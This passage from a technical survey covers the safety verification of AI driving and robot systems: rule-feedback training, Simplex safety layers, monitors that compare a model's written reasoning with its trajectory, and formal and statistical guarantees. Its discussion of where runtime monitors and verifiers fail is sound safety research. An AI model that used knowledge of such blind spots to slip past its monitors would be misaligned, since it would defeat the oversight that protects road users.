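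Researchers have begun to train driving models with this kind of feedback too. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model that outputs throttle and steering directly. A program projects each possible action a short time ahead and checks it against three rules on speed, following distance and giving way, based on the British Highway Code. The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The largest improvement was in giving way to pedestrians, which the model had never done correctly when it was trained only to imitate recorded driving.

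None of the three rules requires the car to make progress. A penalty for departing from what an expert driver did offsets this, but it is fairly weak. When only one rule applies, satisfying it scores 2.05 points more than breaking it, while leaving the throttle closed when the expert opened it fully loses one point. Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods, and the one with the best compliance also produced the most cautious driving. On straight stretches, its model braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two. This caution may be appropriate in a test full of pedestrians and rain. They worked entirely with recorded simulator data, so the results don't show whether the car would reach its destination.

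The same vision model identifies pedestrians for both the training and the test, so neither would reveal a pedestrian it missed.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a drone model that receives a temporal-logic rule along with its instruction, for example to keep a certain distance from a table while circling it. For training, a monitor selects pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, where one flight clearly satisfies the rule and the other clearly breaks it. In simulation, the trained model satisfied the rules 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the original model. Its success at the task, measured separately, fell by at most 1.8 points, which is good evidence that the drone didn't comply simply by giving up on its task.

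### What training adds to a run-time check

If a system also checks every new plan at run time, that check provides the guarantee, and training reduces how many plans it rejects. Xu and colleagues tested this by putting three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model into SafePilot and allowing at most three rounds of repair.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Average attempts | Average tokens |
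|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 3.00 | 5,186 |
| Trained on verified plans | 68.0 | 1.74 | 2,180 |
| Also trained with verifier rewards | 77.5 | 1.50 | 1,783 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, so their number roughly measures the computation used. Imitating verified plans produced most of the reduction in tokens, and the rewards added a smaller one. On a small computer suitable for a robot, this model took about 16 seconds to write a plan, so each avoided attempt matters. For a car, fewer rejections would mean less time in the fallback, which SanDRA used in about a quarter of its driving steps when the traffic rules applied.

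In a test with a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans from a smaller model trained with rewards, and the arm completed 14 of those 19. The other five failed because the arm placed blocks imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough, neither of which the verifier checks. The arm carried out none of the 11 rejected plans.

If the same verifier is used for training and for the run-time check, the check will catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes, because training removes the ones the verifier can detect. For example, a run-time check with the same 15 rules would approve the left-turn plan that no longer waits for oncoming traffic. Developers could keep a few rules out of the training and use them only to test the finished model. If compliance with those rules stayed flat or fell while compliance with the others rose, the model would have learned the particular rules rather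 than safer driving.

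## Supervising models that output a trajectory directly

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs a path for the car, often with a sentence or two of reasoning. It may not output a named action, such as "decelerate", that a verifier can look up in a dictionary, or a plan that a verifier can check step by step. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are of this type, and two of them planned best in Wagner and colleagues' test of rare scenarios.

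NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model small enough to run in a car. It receives video from cameras around the car, the car's recent motion and navigation instructions. A diffusion component then produces the trajectory by refining random numbers step by step. The model writes out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it, which saves computation on routine stretches. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory. A car at 20 m/s travels 3.2 to 3.8 m in that time, compared with 111 m while waiting for GPT-4o in SanDRA.

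A trajectory is in one respect easier to check than a named action such as "decelerate", which covers many ways of braking. A trajectory specifies one way of driving, so a program can compare it directly with every position another car could occupy. Few trajectories would pass this test over their full length, because another car could be almost anywhere after six seconds. But Pek and Althoff's fail-safe method requires checking only the next stretch and a fallback that begins where that stretch ends.

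Outputting a trajectory directly also makes some parts of supervision harder. If the verifier rejects a trajectory, there may be no alternative to try, and some models have no input for the reason it was rejected. The verifier also needs its own list of obstacles, because the network may go from pixels to a path without producing a reliable list.

### NVIDIA's safety checks

NVIDIA doesn't intend Alpamayo to drive unsupervised. According to NVIDIA's web page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company's safety system, Halos, pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". The page gives no details of these checks, but a diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) shows the general arrangement, which is broadly the Simplex design. An end-to-end driving model runs alongside a conventional system with separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails and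 signals about anomalies and uncertainty appear to determine whether the car follows the model's validated plan or a fallback plan.

The most specific description of the guardrails comes from the website Self Driving Cars 360, in what appears to be a repost of an NVIDIA article. It calls them "deterministic, rule-based functions" and lists automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning among them. Many ordinary cars already have these functions. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong.

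None of these documents describes the on-board checks as formally verified. The product brief lists certificates from outside assessors, but these cover things like development processes and the operating system, and do not prove that the car's trajectories are safe.

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, uses formal methods only in programs that analyse simulated drives afterwards. Some of these programs identify the obstacles that matter for safety using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a collision may become unavoidable. The safety case for the whole driving system is statistical. To show with 95% confidence that a certain failure happens less than once in 20,000 hours, NVIDIA needs about 60,000 hours of driving without that failure. By the same rule, a target of one fatal failure in ten million hours would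 require 30 million hours, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation.

NVIDIA may have proofs that it hasn't published, but outsiders can't examine what those proofs assume.

### Letting neural output into the safety layer

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, do publish proofs for a safety layer of this kind. Lui Sha, who devised the original Simplex architecture, is one of the researchers. Their layer runs alongside a neural driving model and protects against one type of fault, an obstacle that the model has missed. It uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that groups neighbouring laser points into objects. In earlier work, members of the group derived a condition under which this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

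y ≥ kx + b

The numbers *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 m, the layer is certain to detect an obstacle 50 cm high from up to 30 m away. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 16 m/s. For an obstacle 30 cm high, detection is certain only within 10 m, which lowers the safe speed to about 8 m/s. The designers therefore have to choose the smallest obstacle the guarantee will cover and keep the car below the corresponding speed.

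This is a clear improvement on relying on a vision model to report every obstacle, because the condition specifies which obstacles the layer might miss. It still assumes that the scanner works correctly.

An earlier version, Perception Simplex, had no information about lanes, so it treated everything in view as if it were in the car's path. A harmless obstacle beside the lane could bring the car to a complete stop. Safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using the neural model's lane estimates to ignore such obstacles, because if the model misplaces the lane boundary, the safety layer may ignore a box directly ahead.

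Bansal and colleagues work out when the safety layer can use the output of neural components without losing its guarantee. They draw the driving software as a graph, where an arrow from one component to another means a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. Whether the safety layer can use a component's output depends on how that component is connected to the neural obstacle detector, whose faults the safety layer is supposed to catch.

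| Connection to the obstacle detector | Example | Can the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream of the detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No |
| Downstream of the detector | Path planning | Excluded, because the proof doesn't cover it |

The layer that checks the detector cannot use preprocessing because a single fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also keep the layer from catching the mistake. Using a downstream component would create a loop in the graph, a case the researchers leave for future work.

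For lane detection, they prove that

P( failure | lanes correct, obstacle detection faulty ) = 0

Perception Simplex had the same guarantee, and neither version guarantees anything when lane detection is faulty. In this sense, the safety layer loses nothing by using the lane estimates. But its actual protection becomes weaker when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault by itself causes a failure, f₂ the probability that an uncaught obstacle fault does so, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both detectors are faulty, the probability of failure is as follows, with an example for f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5:

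| Design | Probability of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer without lane estimates | f₁ | 0.30 |
| Safety layer with lane estimates | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.58 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.86 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on f₃. If a lane fault always misled the safety layer, f₃ would be 1 and the layer would provide no protection in this situation.

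The two faults can also have a common cause. The definition of independence rules out a path from one detector to the other, but not a third component that feeds both. End-to-end networks often compute lanes and obstacles from the same early layers, so glare from a low sun might corrupt both at once. The theorem assumes correct lanes, so it would still be true but wouldn't apply.

The researchers tested the layer in the driving simulator CARLA with an end-to-end model called TransFuser++. They recorded the model's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as though the model had missed the obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with either version of the layer. When the obstacle was just outside the lane, the car completed one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven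 with the version that has lane estimates, which usually released the throttle instead of braking to a stop. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a safety layer.

Information can also travel from the safety layer to the neural one. When an action fails the check, the safety layer sends back its constraints, such as the obstacle's position, and the neural layer recomputes the action once. If the new action fails too, the car brakes. The guarantee still holds because the new action has to pass the same check. TransFuser++ can't accept such constraints, so the researchers tested this part with another planner in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They haven't yet tested both directions in the same system.

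The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still. It also covers vehicles that are moving away, since they leave the car more room to stop. Bansal and colleagues conclude that it applies directly to motorways with separated carriageways. This seems too optimistic, because a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane can end up well within the car's stopping distance, and until that vehicle crosses the line, the layer can only respond by releasing the throttle.

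### A monitor that never took over

A safety layer can make driving worse even if it never takes control. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a probable case. The paper tests a way to improve the text that a driving model called LMDrive receives along with its sensor data. The method combines the instruction "turn left" and a separate warning about pedestrians into one sentence, which tells the model to turn left but yield to the pedestrian crossing from the right. In one version of LMDrive, this raised the driving score from 32.49 to 40.45. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

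Li and colleagues then added a monitor based on the Simplex design. It checks that the predicted path bends at least 20 degrees in the correct direction before a junction where the route turns, and that the car starts moving within about 1.5 seconds of applying the throttle. If the car breaks either rule, CARLA's Traffic Manager takes over for at least a second. This rule-based driving program reads the true positions of all cars and pedestrians from the simulator. No real car has this information, so even a successful takeover would reveal little about driving on a road. They describe the monitor as a heuristic filter without a formal guarantee.

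The monitor recorded no violations in 96 runs, so the fallback never took over. This is a little surprising for the first rule, since a car approaching a junction may correctly drive straight for a while before it turns. Adding the monitor still lowered the score from 40.45 to 35.74. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the software around the monitor, which permanently limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90%. With the improved text, the model steered more sharply to avoid hazards, and the limit restricted these manoeuvres. With the original text, the model rarely steered that hard, and the monitor did no harm.

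This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't repeat the test without the limits, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. If the explanation is right, a seemingly cautious limit can turn a checked or sensible manoeuvre into an unchecked one. A cap on steering has no safety proof, unlike the simple controller in Sha's design.

A simpler monitor, which braked hard whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, did more harm. That threshold is common in collision warning systems, but the driving score of the version with the original text fell from 32.49 to 22.02 because the car kept stopping for false alarms until the simulator ended the run.

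### Comparing the reasoning with the trajectory

Alpamayo's written reasoning could help a monitor because it describes the intended manoeuvre. If the reasoning calls for a lane change to the left and the trajectory leads into the kerb, something has gone wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, an older model with ten billion parameters that plans 6.4 seconds ahead.

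The comparison is useful only if the reasoning is sound. Human annotators judged 100 of the 150 texts reliable, meaning that the stated facts were visible in the images, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the facts justified it. Most of the others contained a factual error, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. About 77% of the texts about following another vehicle were reliable, but only 38% of those about changing lanes.

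In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. This is hard for a program to detect. In one scene, the reasoning was to move slightly left around a rubbish bin on a road that curved to the right. The car did so, moving from 0.96 m right of its lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it, but because of the curve, the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the line along which the car was initially heading.

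Yu and colleagues had four AI models judge whether reasoning and trajectory matched. With only the raw coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. When it also received the car's position relative to the lane, it found 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 matching pairs, for an F1 score of 0.82. The other three models also improved with this information, but none did as well.

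A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, as the annotators' own labels show:

| Trajectory | Differs from the reasoning | Matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | 2 |
| Safe | 19 | 72 |

The monitor with Opus 5.5 flagged all seven unsafe trajectories that did not match their reasoning, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. A more accurate monitor would hardly reduce these false alarms, because one that agreed perfectly with the annotators would have raised 19. It would also have missed the two unsafe trajectories that matched their reasoning. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, five matched their reasoning. A trajectory can match its reasoning and still be unsafe if, for example, the reasoning correctly proposes passing a parked van but the trajectory passes it with too little room.

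The results would probably be worse in a car, because annotators had removed the unreliable reasoning before the test, and nobody could do that on the road. Eight of the 50 trajectories removed with it were unsafe, compared with nine of the 100 that remained.

Judging plans quickly enough is another problem, because the driving model produces a new one every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan. Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, took 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. The researchers didn't time Opus 5.5. They also tried a program that matches phrases in the reasoning to movements of the car. It took two milliseconds but found only 9 of the 26 mismatches. The program didn't use the car's position relative to the lane. A version that did would be worth testing because it would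 be fast and always give the same verdict for the same input.

The method also depends on how much a model's reasoning influences its driving. Yu and colleagues cite a finding from *VLADriveBench* that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its actions, while ORION's does not. Alpamayo 2 Edge reasons only when needed, so on routine stretches a monitor would have no reasoning to compare with the trajectory. Written reasoning can therefore provide an additional warning, but it can't replace checking the trajectory against the road.

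### Predicting the outcome with a learned simulator

Another way to judge a manoeuvre is to predict its outcome. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model, a neural network that has learned from simulated driving how a traffic scene changes after an action. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, first chooses one of seven types of manoeuvre, such as speeding up or changing lanes. The world model then predicts the next second for a few versions of that manoeuvre, from gentle to strong, and the car carries out the version with the lowest penalty.

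Most of the penalty depends on *d*, the smallest predicted distance in metres to another road user. It is

max(0, 8 − d)², plus 100 if d < 3

A version that stays 7 m away scores 1, one that stays 5 m away scores 9, and one that comes within 2.5 m scores about 130. Another term penalises straying too far from the lane centre. Simple emergency rules can override the choice, for instance when a collision is imminent.

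This resembles SanDRA's check but is not a proof. The world model predicts a single future, and after one second its predicted positions are off by an average of 0.85 m. A predicted gap of 3.5 m could easily be a real gap of 2.65 m, or less, since 0.85 m is only an average. Unlike SanDRA's over-approximations, which always err in a known direction, a learned simulator can err in either direction. Its errors may well be largest in the rare scenes where a check matters most.

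The world model still seems to be useful. In 1,000 simulated journeys, the system completed an average of 80% of the route with it and 61% without it, and hard braking fell from 207 events per route without it to 25 with it. The number of journeys with a collision fell from four to two, too small a difference to mean much. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the controller that carries out the manoeuvres also uses the world model's risk signals and drove more cautiously without them. Like Li and colleagues' fallback, the system gets the true state of the traffic from the simulator.

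CARLA's Traffic Manager, driving on its own, collided in 16% of the journeys. Li and colleagues used the same program as their fallback, though with more cautious settings. If their monitor had ever handed control to it, the car might not have been any safer.

A learned simulator would be better suited to helping propose manoeuvres. It could rank them by their likely outcome, and a formal check could then determine whether the car may carry out the top-ranked one.

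### Safe manoeuvres that miss the destination

A car can pass every safety check and still fail at its task. Suppose a delivery car has enough charge for 12 km and has to collect a parcel on a 10 km route. Missing the exit for the depot would add 4 km. If the car stays in its lane and passes the exit, a collision check approves the move because it is safe, but the car now has too little charge to finish the route.

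In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) designed a monitor for such cases. They describe a mission by its required checkpoints, its goal, the areas the car must not enter, and the remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if the car would stay safe and could still complete the mission.

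The researchers tested this in highway-env, the simulator also used for SanDRA, by inserting faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted fuel. They ran 108 trials with each method. The car completed its mission in 44% of trials both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, and in 73% with the new monitor. None of the monitors that checked only driving safety detected any mission faults.

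The monitor has to look far enough ahead. When it predicted only one step, it switched to the fallback about 17 times per trial, and 52% of missions succeeded. When it predicted four steps, it switched about five times per trial, and 72% succeeded.

The fallback took over in all 30 trials that still failed but couldn't rescue the mission, and in 24 of them the car also became unsafe. The fallback follows the lane and slows down, which is a reasonable response to a hazard ahead. But it doesn't return the car to a missed checkpoint, and a car about to pass its exit needs a planner that can take that exit.

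Tsai and Hariri's monitor gives no proof, because it relies on a single prediction of what will happen over a few steps. In the main test, the commands came from a rule-based planner, not a language model. In a smaller test with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

A formal version of the mission check seems within reach. The delivery can be written as

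F depot ∧ F customer ∧ G ¬restricted

with a further predicate if the car has to visit the depot first. On a map, a search like GARV's could find the shortest route that satisfies the formula from the end of the proposed trajectory. If that route is longer than the remaining range, the system should reject the trajectory. This check doesn't require a prediction of what other drivers will do, so it is much easier than proving that the trajectory is free of collisions. It does require a correct map and a reliable estimate of the range, and a road closure or a traffic jam could still make the mission impossible later.

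## What the guarantees rest on

Every proof about a car or a robot holds only under certain conditions. For example, a check that a delivery car can still finish its route depends on a correct map. These conditions differ between systems because the language model has a different job in each. The table compares seven systems, one for each way of dividing the work.

| System | Proposal | What the verifier proves | Who writes the specification | Source of the scene model | After a rejection |
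|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanDRA | A ranked list of manoeuvres | No manoeuvre of a rejected type is safe; with a checked trajectory and fallback, the car stays safe | People | Simulator or recorded traffic | Next manoeuvre, then braking |
| NeuroSTAR | A formula for a traffic law | Whether candidate formulas mean the same | Language models | None needed | Language models revise the formula |
| RoboGuard | A plan | The plan obeys the generated rules | A language model, from people's general rules | The robot's map | Any behaviour that obeys the rules |
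| SafePilot | A plan | The plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal | A language model, with expert review | The user's task description | The model rewrites the plan |
| Two-robot system | A label such as "proceed" | The robots avoid reported obstacles and each other | People | A vision-language model | Hold or stop |
| Training on verdicts | Driving instructions | Which of 15 rules the instructions satisfy | People | Hand-written transition systems | A lower ranking in training |
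| Synergistic Simplex | A driving action | No crash into a detectable stationary obstacle, if the lane estimates are correct | People | Laser scanner and neural lane detection | One new attempt, then braking |

SanDRA's proof doesn't depend on the language model. If GPT-4o ranks the manoeuvres badly, the car brakes more often and arrives later, but the check on each manoeuvre is just as strict.

RoboGuard and the two-robot system both use a language model to produce input that the verifier does not check. If the rule writer forbids turning an oven off, or the vision model overlooks a box, the verifier approves a dangerous action even though its calculations are correct. Zheng and colleagues make the same point with the example of a pedestrian missing from the scene model.

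SafePilot reduces this risk through expert review. The guarantee in Synergistic Simplex holds only when the lane estimates are correct. The training method does not check the next plan.

Designers can let the language model add obstacles and rules to a list from more reliable sources, but never remove any. An invented obstacle or an unnecessary rule usually just stops the robot, so most of the model's mistakes then only reduce performance. The exceptions are when standing still is dangerous or an added prohibition blocks a necessary action.

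### One failure in a million decisions

SanDRA makes five decisions a second in its simulations, or 18,000 an hour. If one of the proof's assumptions failed once in a million decisions, it would fail about once every 56 hours of driving. A taxi on the road for 12 hours a day would have its first such failure within a week on average.

Most such failures would be harmless. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the verifier allowed for, the car crashes only when the gap was already small. The share of failures that can be allowed to cause an accident depends on the target accident rate. To keep a certain kind of accident below one in 20,000 hours, the figure in NVIDIA's example, no more than one in 360 of these failures could lead to it.

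Rates also add up. With five assumptions that each fail once in a million decisions, something could fail as often as every 11 hours.

The average failure rate does not show how failures are spread over time. If fog blinds a camera for ten minutes, the system makes 3,000 bad decisions in a row. At an average of one bad decision in a million, that would happen only once in about 167,000 hours. But a single bad decision lasts a fifth of a second and the next one may correct it, while ten minutes of them leave the car without a valid scene model for many kilometres.

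An experiment would need about three million independent decisions without a failure, or 167 hours of driving, to show a failure rate as low as one in a million. Each version of SanDRA made 2,700 decisions across its 90 runs. Those decisions weren't independent, but even if they had been, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about one in 900.

### What can be proved, measured or only assumed

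A verifier can prove that the car is safe for every movement of other road users within stated limits, but it cannot prove that they will stay within those limits. Some limits are physical. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, and most cars cannot brake as hard as SanDRA's limit of 12 m/s². Other limits are assumptions about conduct, such as that the driver behind keeps a legal distance or that nobody rams the car on purpose. Looser limits are more likely to hold but make the predicted sets larger. A runtime monitor can detect when another driver exceeds a limit, which helps with the next decision, but by then the current manoeuvre has already lost its guarantee.

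The car's own movement is easier to model. Its equations of motion are approximate, and the numbers in them come from measurements. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on a test track may not do so in rain, with worn tyres or with a heavy load. If the errors have a known bound, the rest can be proved. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. A simple safeguard is to assume a cautious braking figure, which requires a longer following distance.

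Designers can avoid some timing assumptions. If the car switches to its fallback whenever the language model answers late, they don't have to guarantee the model's speed. They can also count a late verdict from the verifier as a rejection. A slow verifier then reduces performance, but only a simple timer has to be on time. Without such a rule, they need to know the longest possible running time, and the average is a poor guide to it. In the mobile-robot version of Simplex, the slowest check took about 150 times as long as the average one. Engineers can prove an upper limit for a short program on a simple processor, but for a large program that shares its hardware with others, they can usually only measure running times. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes the same difficulty for monitors that use a language model to predict what will happen next. Queries may take too long for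 driving, so the paper suggests smaller models or predictions prepared in advance.

The verifier is a program, and a proof about its algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in its code. The gaps in SafePilot's printed algorithm and in the two robots' separation condition show how easy such mistakes are to make. Still, proof can do more to support the assumption that the code is correct than it can for the other assumptions. Zheng and colleagues recommend having a complicated program produce a certificate that a small, independent checker can confirm. Only the checker then has to be correct, and it may be short enough to verify completely, although the result still depends on the compiler and the processor.

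A bug in the verifier becomes more serious when the system makes repeated attempts. Suppose a faulty verifier passes one bad plan in a thousand. If a task has no valid solution and the language model makes 20 different attempts, the chance that the verifier passes at least one is about 2%.

The last assumption is that a fallback is always available. Pek and Althoff prove this by induction for a car that starts in a safe state, as long as the assumptions about traffic and the vehicle hold. Brakes, steering and power supply can fail, though, and manufacturers can only measure how often. Systems also usually check the fallback against the same scene model and the same limits on other drivers as the plan it replaces, so an object missing from the model invalidates both checks. The fallback protects the car from a bad proposed plan, but the car needs an independent system, such as emergency braking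 with its own sensor, to protect it when an assumption is wrong.

### Statistical bounds on perception errors

Developers can account for perception errors by measuring them and giving the verifier a margin that covers the error with a known probability. Conformal prediction, which ConformalNL2LTL uses for translation, can compute this margin. Suppose developers compare the reported and true positions of the nearest obstacle in 200 scenes, and the 191st-smallest error is 0.5 m. The verifier then enlarges the obstacle by 0.5 m, which covers the error in the next scene with a probability of at least 95% if that scene comes from the same source as the 200.

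This is better than choosing a margin by intuition, and developers can refine it. Zheng and colleagues point to bounds that depend on the system's state, which might, for instance, be wider for distant objects than for near ones.

However, the probability is far too low for a guarantee that covers only one check at a time. At five decisions a second, a 5% error rate means a failure every four seconds on average. Using the largest of the 200 errors as the margin increases the average time between failures to about 40 seconds. To reduce the rate to one failure in a million decisions, the developers would need at least 999,999 independent scenes, and neighbouring frames of the same video don't count as independent.

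Objects that the model misses entirely cause a worse problem, because they have no position error to measure and the calculation has to treat their error as infinite. If this happens in more than 5% of the calibration scenes, the 95% margin is infinite too, and the robot has to treat the whole room as occupied. Both vision models that Xiao and colleagues tested missed objects far more often than that.

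The guarantee also depends on new scenes coming from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. This may not hold if a car calibrated in Munich drives in Naples. The car's decisions also change what it sees, since a car that follows more closely sees less of the road ahead. Even if the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all scenes. If nine scenes in ten are clear and the margin holds in 99% of those, it could hold in only 59% of foggy scenes and still reach 95% overall. Developers can calibrate for fog separately if they have enough foggy scenes and the car can detect fog.

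### Checking the language model's own policy

The proofs in the training study covered individual plans, and the language model itself didn't appear in them. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put it there. They treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state:

π(s) = O( f( I(s) ) )

Here I turns the state *s* into a prompt, f is the language model, and O reads the action from its answer. The environment is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and gives the probability of each next state after each action.

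The tool starts from the first state, queries the language model for an action, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This produces a complete map of what can happen when the language model chooses the actions. A model checker called Storm then calculates the exact probability of an unwanted event, such as a taxi running out of fuel.

One test was a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with a goal in the far corner and several holes. The agent moves as intended a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of five small language models had a 96 to 98% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a conventional agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it could never reach the goal either, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest path passes through seven. The models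 had only 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, and the calculation of these probabilities would be just as exact for a good model.

The larger obstacle is size. The biggest case that Gross and colleagues completed, a toy stock market with 691 states and 1,899 transitions, took 678 seconds, or about a second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17-state ice grid and didn't finish the stock market within five hours.

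Traffic has far more states. If four cars can each be in one of three lanes, at one of 100 positions and at one of 20 speeds, each car has 6,000 possible states and the four together have about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Querying every state would take about 41 million years at one query a second, or 41 years at a million queries a second. Not every combination is reachable, but many are, because other drivers can act in so many different ways.

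The result also holds only for the exact model, prompt and random seed in the test, and only if the model sees the current state without any history. A silent update to a commercial model would invalidate it. For a problem this small, the developers could store the answers the tool has already collected for every reachable state in a table and have the robot use that instead. The robot would then not need the language model during operation, and a check of the table would cover exactly what the robot does.

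### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far proofs can extend beyond tasks like these. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the most ambitious case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't justify trusting a powerful AI system in a critical role, and that developers should instead supply the three parts of a formal guarantee: a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier whose proof others can check.

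The scheme allows the world model to include uncertainty and the proof to establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm. It also describes several levels of rigour for each component, so that developers can improve one at a time. By that standard, the learned simulator in *Reason–Imagine–Act* is a weak world model, because nobody can inspect what it has learned. SanDRA's equations and acceleration limits are much stronger, since anyone can read and dispute them. The scheme's advantage is that people can examine the three components separately, even if they can't understand the AI system itself.

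In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, where the dangers are. He argues that the world is too complex to model in the detail needed for the threats that worry people most. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect. He also doubts that advanced AI would remove these obstacles in time.

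Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be coarse and still useful as long as it is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that could happen. She also argues that limited specifications can still give useful guarantees.

Autonomous driving supports both Ammann's and Dickson's arguments. Set-based prediction is a coarse, sound model of the kind Ammann has in mind. It limits how other cars can move without modelling what their drivers want, and that is enough to prove that a manoeuvre avoids them. But Dickson's point about starting conditions applies fully to perception, because the verifier can't use acceleration limits to account for a car that the sensors missed. A sound model would have to treat every doubtful part of the scene as occupied, and a robot that does this may hardly move.

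Coarse models also work best where harm has a simple geometric definition. A collision can be defined as two shapes overlapping, but no geometric rule can determine whether a bottle is safe to hand to someone.

Zheng and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept the use of a general-purpose model without a complete proof, but say developers should prove what they can, test the rest, and use a Simplex architecture to restrict what the unproved parts may do. Contracts connect the components. Each contract lists what a component assumes and what it should deliver if those assumptions hold. A perception contract might state that in daylight, reported positions are accurate to within 0.5 m at distances up to 60 m. The planner's proof then has to cover errors of up to 0.5 m, and a monitor has to check that it is still daylight. When the developers replace the perception model, they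 can keep the planner's proof if the new model meets the same contract.

They also want components to be able to report "unknown" instead of guessing. A vision model with that option could mark a patch of floor as unclear, and the verifier could keep the robot off it. This would help with a dim or blurred object, but not when the model is wrongly confident that the floor is empty.

A monitor may need a threshold, such as the level of uncertainty at which the safe controller takes over, and developers can find a sensible value by testing. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee. For the same reason, they oppose combining proofs, statistics and test results into a single confidence score.

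Their position fits the seven systems best, since each already combines proof with something weaker. But it doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is showing that the perception model meets its contract. The available evidence for that is statistical. The work is also a research agenda with no experiments of its own, so we don't yet know whether a chain of such contracts would hold in a real car.

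### How a proof enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim such as "the car is sufficiently safe" and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for writing safety cases and applies it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a camera and accepts user instructions.

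Yu and colleagues first looked for hazards by asking what could go wrong in nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. Ordinary hazard analysis considers only dangerous events, but they added safe ones because a car that refuses every instruction would be useless. The resulting safety case has separate branches for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. An instruction to reverse belongs in the first branch if somebody is standing behind the car and in the second if the way is clear.

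The safety case is also limited to stated conditions. SimLingo drives in the CARLA simulator and relies on a camera, and the simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, so the safety case doesn't cover real roads. The method uses the system's documentation as evidence and doesn't require a formal proof, but a verifier could strengthen the branch of the argument about dangerous instructions. If the verifier checked the resulting trajectory before the car carried out an instruction, the argument would no longer depend on SimLingo recognising the danger itself.

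A proof can serve as evidence for one of the smaller claims, and each of its assumptions then becomes a further claim. For a car that follows another vehicle, part of the argument might look like this:

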